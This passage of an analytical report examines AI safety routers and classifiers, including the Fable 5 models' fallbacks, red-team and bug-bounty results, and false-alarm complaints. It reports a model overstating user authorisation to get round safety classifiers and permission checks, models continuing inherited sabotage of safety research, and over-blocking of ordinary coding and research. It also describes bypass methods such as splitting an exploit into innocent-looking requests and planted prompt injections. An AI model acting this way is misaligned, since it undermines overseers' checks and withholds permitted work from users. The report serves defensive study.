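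Keeping only the highest scores, instead of an average, removes the dilution. But a prompt of 900,000 tokens then has 900,000 chances to produce a high score, and this probe flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. A variant with more internal components flagged 82%. These rates were high partly because Kramár and colleagues had set every threshold on short inputs, and a threshold that is right for a few hundred tokens is too low for the highest score among nearly a million.

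The selected probe takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so a harmful sentence can stand out but a single odd word usually can't. This cut misses on long prompts to 3% without any long training examples. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much because the data no longer fitted in the processors' memory. Flash Lite, a small language model, missed more than half of the long attacks, so the problem isn't limited to probes.

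Gradual attacks were harder to catch without raising false alarms. A probe that kept only the highest scores cut the misses from 36% to 3% but flagged about 70% of the harmless security conversations. The selected probe missed 26% of the gradual attacks, three times its miss rate on short attacks, even though its training data included synthetic conversations of this kind. In general, the classifiers that missed fewer gradual attacks flagged more of the harmless security conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, missed half as many attacks as the selected probe but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The percentages suggest that there were only about 60 harmless conversations, so small differences in false-alarm rates mean little, but the overall trade-off is clear. Gradual attacks are probably harder to catch because the evidence is spread thinly over many turns and no single passage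 may look very bad. A probe that relies on its ten strongest tokens can't add up that evidence.

### Adding up weak evidence

A running risk score is meant to add up risk across steps. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one for agents in *DreamGuard*. In their example, an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to the folder. Each action is routine, but together they publish a confidential document.

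Before each action, DreamGuard updates a compact numerical summary of everything so far. The summary stays the same size however long the job gets, so a check doesn't need more computation as the history grows. A small neural network uses the summary to predict the state that the action would lead to. It then scores that state for immediate danger, the chance that the action itself does harm, and for accumulating risk, the chance that the job is heading towards harm.

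The second score is hard to train because the early steps aren't harmful in themselves. Lin and colleagues labelled them by working backwards. In a job that went wrong, an action taken *d* steps before the first harmful one gets the target

exp(−(*d* − 1)/ρ)

up to a fixed number of steps back, and every action in a safe job gets zero. If ρ is 2, the last step before the harm gets 1, the one before it 0.61 and the one before that 0.37. Moving a file can therefore have a high target in one job and a target of zero in another. What the network learns is, in effect, how often a job that begins this way ends badly.

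Single scores of this kind are noisy, so DreamGuard smooths them in two ways. It takes a plain average *w* over the last few steps, and also keeps a running average over the whole job:

*r*(*t*) = β*r*(*t* − 1) + (1 − β)*p*(*t*)

Here *p*(*t*) is the accumulating-risk score at step *t*, and β sets how slowly old evidence fades. The system then combines both averages with the immediate-danger score *h*. Leaving out the weights that Lin and colleagues put on each term, the combination is

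*S* = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

so *S* is high if any of the three is high, or if several are moderately high. The numbers below are invented, with β set to 0.8.

| Action | Immediate danger *h* | Accumulating risk *p* | Running average *r* | Recent average *w* | Combined *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the internal file | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Move it to the workspace | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
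| Create a public link | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

DreamGuard blocks an action if its immediate danger passes one threshold, and holds it for a cautious intervention if *S* passes another. Suppose these thresholds are 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. A guard that judged only immediate danger would let all three actions through, since the highest immediate danger score is 0.40. DreamGuard would let the agent find and move the file, then hold the public link.

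In tests, DreamGuard stepped in before the first harmful action in 96.3% of the unsafe jobs where risk built up over time. A guard that stopped every job at the first step would score 100% on this measure, so task utility matters too. When Lin and colleagues ran DreamGuard on live agents, it kept 90.4% of task utility, but its safety rate was only 72.9%. The comparison with other guards comes from the people who built DreamGuard. A check took 25 milliseconds on average, while guards that have a language model reread the history often take several seconds per step.

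A running score has to fade over time, but no single rate works in every case. With β at 0.9, the running average halves after about seven harmless steps and falls to a tenth after 22, so an attacker can insert enough routine work between risky steps to let it drop. With a slower rate, an honest user who once handled a sensitive file would have later actions held unnecessarily. A compact summary can also lose details, such as which of 40 files was confidential, and that detail may be what makes the public link dangerous.

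### How late the flag comes

On a task with many steps, a router can reach the right decision too late. The clearest published example is the ExploitBench result for Fable 5, in which the cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes after an average of 27 turns. The episodes were ten attempts at each of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Each attempt could last up to 300 turns, and in half of them the test software prompted the model to keep trying if it gave up early.

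The 407 catches out of 410 are reassuring about long attacks. The three misses are 0.7% of the total, and allowing for chance, the true miss rate on attacks like these is probably no higher than about 2%. An attacker who needs hundreds of turns of Fable's help to build an exploit would almost certainly lose that help before finishing.

The average wait of 27 turns is less reassuring, because it doesn't show what Fable did before the flag. The task is to build an exploit, so topic drift is a poor explanation for the delay. A high detection rate over a long attack also doesn't imply a high rate over a short one. If each turn had the same independent chance of a flag, an average wait of 27 turns would put that chance at about 3.7%. An attack of 300 turns would then almost never finish without a flag, but an attack of ten turns would do so 69% of the time. The real chance surely varies, since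 reading source code looks more innocent than writing an attack, and later turns are probably much more likely to be flagged.

ExploitBench awards up to 16 points for an attack's progress, from reaching the faulty code, through causing a crash, to running any code the attacker likes. The most useful figure would be Fable 5's score at the moment its classifiers flagged the attack, but Anthropic decided not to report cyber scores for that model. It says the classifiers fire so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8, the model that takes over. Anthropic gives averages of 5.56 for Opus 4.8 and 10.75 for Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 without the extra safeguards.

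That is indirect evidence that the early turns provide little help. If Fable had done much of the difficult work before the flag, Opus could have built on it, and the pair should have done clearly better than Opus alone. However, the test didn't include a human expert, who might get more out of a half-finished analysis than Opus does.

How much delay is tolerable depends on how many steps the harm takes. A flag at turn 27 is early for an exploit that takes hundreds of steps. The refund change does its damage in one action, when the new code goes live, so a flag one turn later would be too late to prevent it. A router has to judge each action like that before it runs, as Claude Code's auto mode does.

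Anthropic also ran a broader audit of Fable 5 with its safeguards switched on. A version of Opus 4.8 without safeguards played a user trying to misuse the system. It ran about 440 investigations of up to 50 actions each, most of which included many separate conversations. Fable fell back to Opus in over half of the conversation transcripts, and the system as a whole seemed harder to misuse than Opus 4.8.

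The "over half" figure doesn't measure recall, because the audit's misuse measures also covered fraud, sexual content and election tampering, which are outside the classes that trigger Fable's fallback. A transcript without a fallback could be a miss or, for example, a fraud attempt that Fable refused by itself.

In this audit, Anthropic charted the block rate per turn, per branch (one continuous line of conversation) and per investigation. If the classifiers block one turn in an investigation with five branches of eight turns each, the block rate is 2.5% per turn, 20% per branch and 100% per investigation. The per-turn rate is the one that shows how often a user gets interrupted. The per-investigation rate is better for judging whether a persistent attacker triggers any block, since a developer can look into an account after just one. Comparing one product's per-turn rate with another's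 per-investigation rate would be meaningless.

### What changes when another model takes over

When a Fable model falls back, requests flagged for offensive cybersecurity currently go to Opus 4.8, and those flagged for biology, chemistry or frontier AI development go to the newer Opus 5.

The new model inherits the conversation, including plans and half-finished work that it didn't produce. In the running example, it gets the blood test, the refund code and the exploit request together. If the earlier work was already going wrong, the new model might continue it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, studied a similar situation, and Anthropic published the results with Opus 5. The testers started each model partway through a task in which the earlier steps, written as if the model had taken them, were sabotaging safety research. Mythos 5 continued the sabotage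 13.6% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 0.1% for Opus 5. So in this respect, the models that take over from Fable 5 are safer than the one they replace. But the test covers only research sabotage, so it shouldn't be expected to predict how a model handles an inherited refund change.

The comparison is less favourable with later models. Anthropic ran its standard behavioural audit on Fable 5.1 with all the classifiers and fallbacks in place, using about 720 investigations per model. The audit found minor regressions on several measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. These occurred because the system's score includes the actions of any less aligned model that takes over. Opus 4.8 probably caused most of the effect, since Opus 5 behaved slightly better overall than the model underlying Fable 5.1.

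Anthropic compared Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which had no cyber classifiers and never switched models. Because several things differed at once, the result is harder to interpret than the earlier audit of Opus 5. In about 1,000 investigations per model, Opus 5 with its safeguards, which can fall back to Opus 4.8, did worse on offensive cybersecurity than Opus 5 without them, though still better than earlier models.

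Anthropic argues that the full system is safer anyway. At scores this low, the audit mostly measures whether a model is willing to give slight help, not how much damage that help could do. A somewhat more willing model that can't build the exploit may well be less dangerous than a reluctant one that can. The argument is sound as long as the gap in ability is large, and it makes the fallback model's limits part of the safeguard. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful break in Fable 5.1's own attack evaluations ran on the fallback model. The argument doesn't help with the refund change, because that user needs a careful and capable programmer and switching to a slightly less careful and capable model only makes the help worse.

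Some of that loss is measurable. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and paddo notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of long tasks done through a computer's command line. Anthropic's footnote attributed the gap to cyber safeguards, though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

How long to stay with a model after switching to it is a separate choice from whether to switch. By default, LiteLLM's router used to keep a session on whichever model handled its first message, partly so that providers could reuse their stored copy of the conversation instead of processing it again. Lo found that this lowered quality and saved nothing. In 4,684 cases where a conversation returned to an earlier model, the stored copy was still usable 97.4% of the time with a five-minute storage limit. The router now chooses a model at each turn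 by default.

Security is a stronger reason than expense to keep a conversation on the fallback model, because if Fable returned after every blocked message, an attacker could collect its help on all the steps that weren't flagged. Anthropic lets the user decide when to switch back to Fable. The user can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or send it to a weaker model. Someone who wants Fable to write the refund change after asking for an exploit would do better to open a new conversation, though the checks also cover Claude's memory, which may bring up the old topic.

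## Tests against deliberate manipulation

Two teams tested the cybersecurity safeguards that Claude Fable 5 launched with and got different results. An unnamed partner of Anthropic sent single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks. Fable 5 complied with none of them. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak that worked on single requests about finding and exploiting software flaws.

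Both results can be right. The partner used public jailbreaks, which Anthropic could already have trained against. The institute's testers looked for a new jailbreak and could adjust it each time it failed.

Attackers look for a disguise that the router misses and then keep using it, so an average error rate is a poor measure of how well the router resists them. Calibration guarantees stop holding for the same reason. A test is more useful if it reports who attacked the system, what access they had, how long they took and what they got.

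Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but not to be perfectly robust. It worries more about universal jailbreaks than about task-specific ones.

### The attacks on Fable 5

Most of the testers worked from a set of realistic offensive tasks, such as creating ransomware or compromising a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if Fable 5 didn't complete one, it was probably because of its safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

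| Tester | Target | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Single answers, then several steps of some longer tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two task-specific jailbreaks, no universal one |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
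| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two efforts of about five days | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |

The institute spent its two extra days extending the jailbreak to agentic work. It sometimes got several malicious steps through but could not reliably complete a long task. It was still modifying the attack when Fable 5 launched. The institute warned that these were interim results from a compressed testing period, and that it had to adapt its methods substantially to long tasks. The time it took is therefore a poor way to compare Fable 5 with other models.

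The results only partly met Anthropic's own expectation. The protection on single answers lasted hours rather than days, but the protection on long tasks did better, as it had on ExploitBench. 10a Labs, another testing company, spent about 20 hours trying to get ransomware built and failed. It found that the classifiers responded to risky keywords and also to the broader pattern of an operation once enough of its pieces appeared together.

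The bug bounty, which pays people for jailbreaks they find, drew 100,000 attempts, but many were probably small variations on the same idea, since Anthropic estimates that they took around 1,000 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds each. Participants also worked under restrictions that a real attacker could avoid. They had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. The public competition used Opus 4.8 in place of Fable 5, with the same classifier but a different probe. The private one used Fable 5, but it was short and participants had to pass verification, which kept the number of attempts down.

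Both successes in the public competition came on simpler tasks with more legitimate uses. Two successes in 100,000 attempts is good evidence that people working by hand, without much time, will usually fail, but weaker evidence that a skilled team with its own software would fail too.

Anthropic's automated attacker had more freedom, since it could rewind the conversation after a block or break a task into smaller pieces. It was a version of Opus 4.7 trained to help with anything. It completed 73% of the tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, each with its default safeguards, but only 5% against Fable 5. Because the attacker stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that Fable 5's safeguards made misuse much harder. But the 5% is not a reliable estimate of how often attacks in general would succeed. Anthropic built this attacker to help improve its classifiers, so they may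 stop its methods more reliably than an outsider's. A more capable attacking model might also complete more tasks.

Trajectory Labs, an expert team, got Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser while the model was protected by Fable's safeguards. The team had developed its approach on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. Changing the safeguards therefore delayed the team but didn't make its earlier work useless.

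### Permitted requests that add up to an attack

In the most informative test of Fable 5.1, the September model, the router sorted very few requests wrongly. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented software flaws. According to Anthropic, the testers never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak, but they reported 11 sessions as possible breaks.

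In one of these, Fable 5.1 had found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that each looked like defensive or educational work, without telling Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. When they stated the aim, the safeguards blocked the request.

Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four did, but only with help from a second, less capable model. In three of them, the second model assembled the exploit from general material that Fable 5.1 had written. The fourth concerned Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in widely used logging software. In that session, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components as separate tasks in fresh conversations and ran the script that combined them. The second model wrote the component that aimed the attack at its target.

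This is a practical example of decomposition, which, according to the theoretical argument above, filters can't rule out. Under Anthropic's policy, the router was right to allow each request, so better accuracy on single requests would not have changed the result. The harmful part was the plan that connected the requests, and Fable 5.1 never received it. A stricter policy could block some of the requests, but they included fixes for known flaws and tests to verify them, which defenders need every day.

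Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5, was good at judging a conversation as a whole. In one test, a simulated user asked for the parts of a covert influence campaign one at a time and presented each as a separate technical question. The model refused the later requests because of what the user had already assembled through the earlier ones. In tests on violent extremism, it also kept weighing the earlier messages when the user asked to "start fresh" partway through. This helps only if the requests arrive in the same conversation, because the model can't see earlier conversations unless the system carries some memory across. A developer could link conversations from the same account, but an attacker may use several accounts or do the last part of the work on another company's model.

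How much Fable 5.1 contributed to the four exploits is harder to settle. Anthropic stresses that the second model supplied the critical steps in every case, and expects that less capable models would get comparable results unaided. That expectation is plausible for old, well-documented flaws. A direct test would give the second model the same tasks and the same human help without Fable 5.1. If it succeeded about as often, the sessions would show a limit of routing but not much added danger. If it usually failed, the permitted pieces would matter much more than they appear to.

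Other tests of Fable 5.1 found less. 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan, which runs the bug bounty with Anthropic, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. In 24 tests on code with a known flaw, it got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which the policy allows. It did not get a working exploit.

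Anthropic also reran its own automated attacker and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Anthropic had added seven tasks, removed two and tightened the grading, so these results can't be compared directly with the earlier 5%. The September results are only a reasonable first guess for Fable 5.2, because each model needs its own probe and a new probe can have different weaknesses.

### Text planted for the agent to read

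Someone other than the user can try to manipulate a router. For example, the agent working on the refund code might open recent refund requests to test its change, and one might contain instructions to the agent that a customer wrote in the comments box. This is a prompt injection, and it succeeds if the agent follows the instructions.

Models have become better at ignoring planted instructions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result to date on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, and describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on a similar outside test. These benchmarks measure whether the model obeys the planted text. A router can still misclassify that text even if the model ignores it.

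Planted text might get a harmful action through by making it look approved. Claude Code's action classifier already has trouble judging consent even when the user is honest. Suspicious text in a document might also cause a false alarm that moves an innocent conversation to the weaker model. An attacker might plant such text just to disrupt someone's work, or because the weaker model is easier to mislead. A router trained to detect misuse should be harder to mislead than the cost-saving routers that Kassem and colleagues fooled with irrelevant keywords, but it still has to rely on text that a stranger may have written.

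The agent itself can also undermine a check. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 1 in 10,000 monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. A router that relies on the agent's account of what the user approved can therefore be wrong even when nobody is attacking it. Fixed limits on what the agent can do still apply if nobody notices that the account is false.

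### What a bypass costs and what it gives

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. If so, checking whether a bypass exists is a poor way to judge a router, because one nearly always will. How hard a bypass is to find, and how much an attacker gains from it, can differ greatly between systems.

The first public dispute about Fable 5 concerned this difference. Researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded to their report by placing export controls on the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

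Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The bypass was real, but it gave an attacker nothing that weaker models couldn't already provide. Although Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, anyone with the report could repeat the comparison on the other models, so the comparison is better evidence than a general assurance.

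Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different offensive tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack.
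- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the method.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however broad or easy it is. Reviewers can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if no quick fix exists, or if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

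A jailbreak's severity on this scale can change over time, even if the model doesn't. In the Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, because the example assumes no other tool could find it then. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the same jailbreak producing the same output would score zero. The Fable 5.1 session that targeted Log4Shell would presumably rate low for the same reason. Severity can also rise. A jailbreak that a trusted researcher keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, but it would get the full discoverability score as soon as someone posted it online.

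One of Anthropic's main claims is that it has found no evidence of a jailbreak that is critical on this scale for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is a universal one that is easy to find and use, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took a skilled team months and stayed secret might fall below that level and still be very useful to the team. The claim also covers only jailbreaks that Anthropic knows about, and someone who plans to use one has no reason to report it.

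### Whether the delay is long enough

If every router can eventually be beaten, a router's value depends on what the developer does while it delays attackers. Attackers may leave enough traces for the developer to notice them, close their accounts and fix the weakness, but the most dangerous ones may have the patience and money to get through anyway.

Some good evidence supports the hopeful view. In less than three weeks, Anthropic trained and deployed a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic has also improved its monitoring. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prompts Claude to assess the safety of each conversation right after it responds. This takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words. On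 Fable 5, the system flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Since June, it has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

Those percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so an attack that fools both doesn't count as a miss. If 1 conversation in 10,000 were a high-priority case, the system would flag more than 100 harmless conversations for each one it caught, so human reviewers would depend heavily on the priority score that Zhang and colleagues have the model give each conversation. The model that answered the request also makes the assessment, so a cover story that persuaded it to answer might also mislead its assessment. A harmful task split across conversations could pass this check, as it passed the router, because each conversation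 looks innocent.

Patching has limits too. The 99% figure applies to one technique, and the new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. Trajectory Labs needed five days to adapt its older approach to new safeguards, while the Amazon fix took more than two weeks. If attackers could regularly adapt faster than Anthropic could patch, they would have a working method most of the time. The comparison between the two times is rough because government controls complicated the Amazon case, and Anthropic has promised to begin preliminary fixes immediately for the most severe jailbreaks.

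Some attackers have the resources. In 2025, suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code to attempt intrusions into roughly 30 organisations, and the model carried out most of the operation. Zhang and colleagues note that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. The UK institute made real progress in a few days, so a well-funded group with months to spend could probably go further. It might also decide not to try if a less protected model can do nearly as well.

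For long cyberattacks, the evidence so far better supports the hopeful view. The attacker needs help over many steps, each step is another chance to flag the activity, and closing the account halfway through can still prevent the damage. That depends on someone reading the flags in time, so the router needs to be combined with monitoring and access control. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats these as two separate safeguards, alongside training data filtering, safety training and pre-release testing.

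Delaying an attacker by a few days is much less useful when one answer is enough to do harm. The institute got single answers from Fable 5 within hours, and monitoring after the response can identify the person who asked, but by then they have the answer. One answer is usually a small part of a cyberattack, but in biology a single missing step might be all an otherwise capable group needs, so a router there has to prevent even one success.

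## What deployed routers have shown

When Claude Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, it fell back to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic figures reported by the trade news site CMOtech UK. Public use has since produced a lot of evidence about false alarms, because people notice them and complain, but much less about misses, which look like ordinary helpful answers.

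### The safeguard that users couldn't see

At first, Fable 5 itself answered requests about frontier AI development instead of falling back, but the system deliberately made it worse at the task without telling the user. Anthropic describes this original safeguard as a runtime modification of the model's capabilities. According to the original system card, as quoted by Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, the system could alter the prompt, add steering vectors (numbers that push the model's activations in a chosen direction) or apply a small set of extra trained weights.

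Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time to build. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, with very few false alarms, according to the company's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. This reasoning has some merit, because an attacker who gets a notice after every block can keep rewording the request until the notices stop.

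Hyrax gives Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures imply a heavy burden on the organisations concerned. The safeguard would have weakened about 30% of their requests if they sent an average amount of traffic, and about 3% if they sent ten times the average.

When an experiment failed, a researcher at one of these organisations couldn't tell whether the idea was bad or the system had weakened the model. People also couldn't report false alarms, so outsiders had no good way to check the claim that there were very few. Anthropic apologised for what it called "the wrong tradeoff" and announced on June 11 that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. It still defended the restriction itself, telling Fortune (2026) that most coding and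 machine learning work was unaffected.

### Withdrawal, return and retuning

The next day, the export controls that followed Amazon's report took Fable 5 offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1.

Anthropic argues that the Amazon researchers reached only the safety margin. It adds that government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If that is right, every user lost access for almost three weeks because researchers bypassed a block on mostly harmless content. A wide margin is supposed to absorb small failures like this one. But an outsider who gets an answer the system was supposed to block can't easily tell whether the breach is minor, especially when the developer has described the blocked area as dangerous.

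After a bypass, Fable 5 came back with the new cyber classifier, which raised more false alarms in routine coding. Anthropic's announcement didn't say how many more. Someone asking for the refund change, who had nothing to do with the bypass, was therefore somewhat more likely to get the weaker model in July than in June.

In biology, by contrast, an August update cut fallbacks by 85%. Anthropic expected the update to help healthcare professionals with clinical work and people with everyday health questions, but Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

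Neither announcement gave an overall miss rate. If recall had dropped from 99% to 90%, ten times as many restricted requests would have got through, but users would have noticed only that the product was less annoying.

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with further changes to the safety interventions. In twelve weeks, Anthropic had changed what the router flagged, or what happened after a flag, at least four times, so the launch figure of 5% was soon out of date.

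### Who gets the fallbacks

Even at launch, few users had fallbacks at the average rate of 5%, because fallbacks, like false alarms in general, cluster by subject. If 3% of users were biologists who had a fallback in every session, and everyone else had one in 1% of sessions, the average would be only about 4%.

In tests from around the launch, the rate depended a lot on the type of work. The benchmark figures come from Anthropic's system card and from *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch.

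| Work | Share with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (ten tests of useful work) | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many subjects) | 9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 20.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam (long agent tasks) | About 35% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

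The rows count different things. A session can contain many requests and is counted after a single flag, so the rate per request in ordinary use must have been lower, which widens the contrast with the last row. An exam question also gives a classifier less context than a conversation would, which may raise the benchmark rates.

The command-line result is the most relevant to programmers. About one in five Terminal-Bench trials set off the safeguards, even though the benchmark doesn't test hacking. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the launch settings "a little too trigger-happy".

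The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* reports that customers and researchers triggered the safeguards with their first message, even when it was only a greeting. This is a weak source, but the complaint is plausible because the classifiers also check the system prompt and list of tools that a developer's software usually sends with every request. If a laboratory's system prompt describes its virology work, or one of its tools is named after a pathogen database, that text could set off the classifier whatever the user types. Rewording the question wouldn't help, and every session would fail the same way.

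Anthropic asked people to report mistaken flags. A message thread copied in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* lists a feedback command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down button on fallbacks in the apps and an appeal form for developers. These reports help the company find false alarms, but counting them wouldn't give a false-alarm rate, because many people don't report flags and some switch to another product instead. Some reports may also dispute flags that Anthropic considers correct, such as a flag on a vaccine researcher's request.

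### Benchmarks that measured two models

Fallback also made it hard for independent testers to evaluate Fable 5. Claude Code recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Testers who used the API had to choose between retrying refused prompts on Opus and marking them as failures.

Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, scored Fable 5 both with Opus answering the blocked questions and with refusals counted as failures. On its overall index, the scores were 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. The safeguards must have blocked at least 37% of the questions to cause that drop. The overall index barely changed, just as an average over all sessions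 barely changes when a biologist can't use the product.

Both scores are valid. The first reflects what a customer gets with the fallback turned on, and the second is closer to what a developer gets without it. To measure the underlying model's capability, a tester would need a third score from a version with its safeguards off, which the public could not access.

Anthropic did have that access and published some of the comparisons. On SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, scored 80.3%. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%.

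The Terminal-Bench loss is larger than the fallback rate alone would explain. If Opus had taken over a random 20.9% of the trials, Fable 5 should have lost about 1.1 points relative to Mythos 5, but it lost 3.7. The flagged tasks may be those where the stronger model has the biggest lead, or changing models partway through a task may itself lower the score. With a few hundred trials per model, some of the difference could also be chance.

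On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it worked on alone and 17.6% of those where Opus took part. The second group may have been harder, so the gap isn't a reliable measure of how much falling back to Opus lowered the pass rate.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of abstract reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because of a different safeguard. Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to hand over its private questions. Anthropic needs the stored conversations to look for misuse that its classifiers missed.

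### ChatGPT and emotional conversations

OpenAI received similar complaints nine months earlier, in September 2025, about its ChatGPT router, which switches to a reasoning model when a conversation shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI chose reasoning models because they follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

By the end of the month, a test in ChatGPT was switching models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that this category was much broader than acute distress. It also reported that users had identified a separate model called "gpt-5-chat-safety" as one of those that conversations were switched to.

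The wider category would include many people who were in no danger, such as someone describing a breakup or a parent's death. Flagging them no longer counted as a false alarm under the new definition, but they still lost the model they had chosen. Many had chosen GPT-4o, an older model, and in the statement Willison quoted, Turley was responding to what he called strong reactions from them. ChatGPT would say which model was active only if the user asked, so people had to discover the switch for themselves. This was still more open than Anthropic's first safeguard on AI development, because a suspicious user could find out.

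With advice from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to recognise distress and respond to it better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the work reduced responses that fell short of the desired behaviour by 65–80%. That figure measures the quality of the answers, not how often the router picked the right conversations. But a better default model reduces the harm from a routing miss, because the person still gets a reasonably careful answer. OpenAI's switch to GPT-5 Instant for some of these conversations that month also makes more sense once the fast model can handle them.

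Anthropic can't use this remedy for Fable's restricted classes. OpenAI could make the default answer safer for someone in distress without making it less useful, but Anthropic wants to withhold useful answers to exploit requests.

### Codex and suspected cyber misuse

OpenAI's router for cybersecurity is closer to Fable's. It arrived with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* says the model was trained to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those to steal credentials, and that classifiers look for signs of suspicious activity. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, reports that when the classifiers found a high-risk signal, the system sent the whole request to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cyber work, and showed the user a notice. The user could report a mistake with a feedback command.

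OpenAI warned from the start that developers and security professionals might be affected while it calibrated the classifiers. Some early flags apparently came from a bug, since fixed, that marked people for cyber abuse by mistake. A developer can infer from a rise in complaints that something is wrong, but not whether the cause is a bug, a badly placed threshold or a deliberate safety margin.

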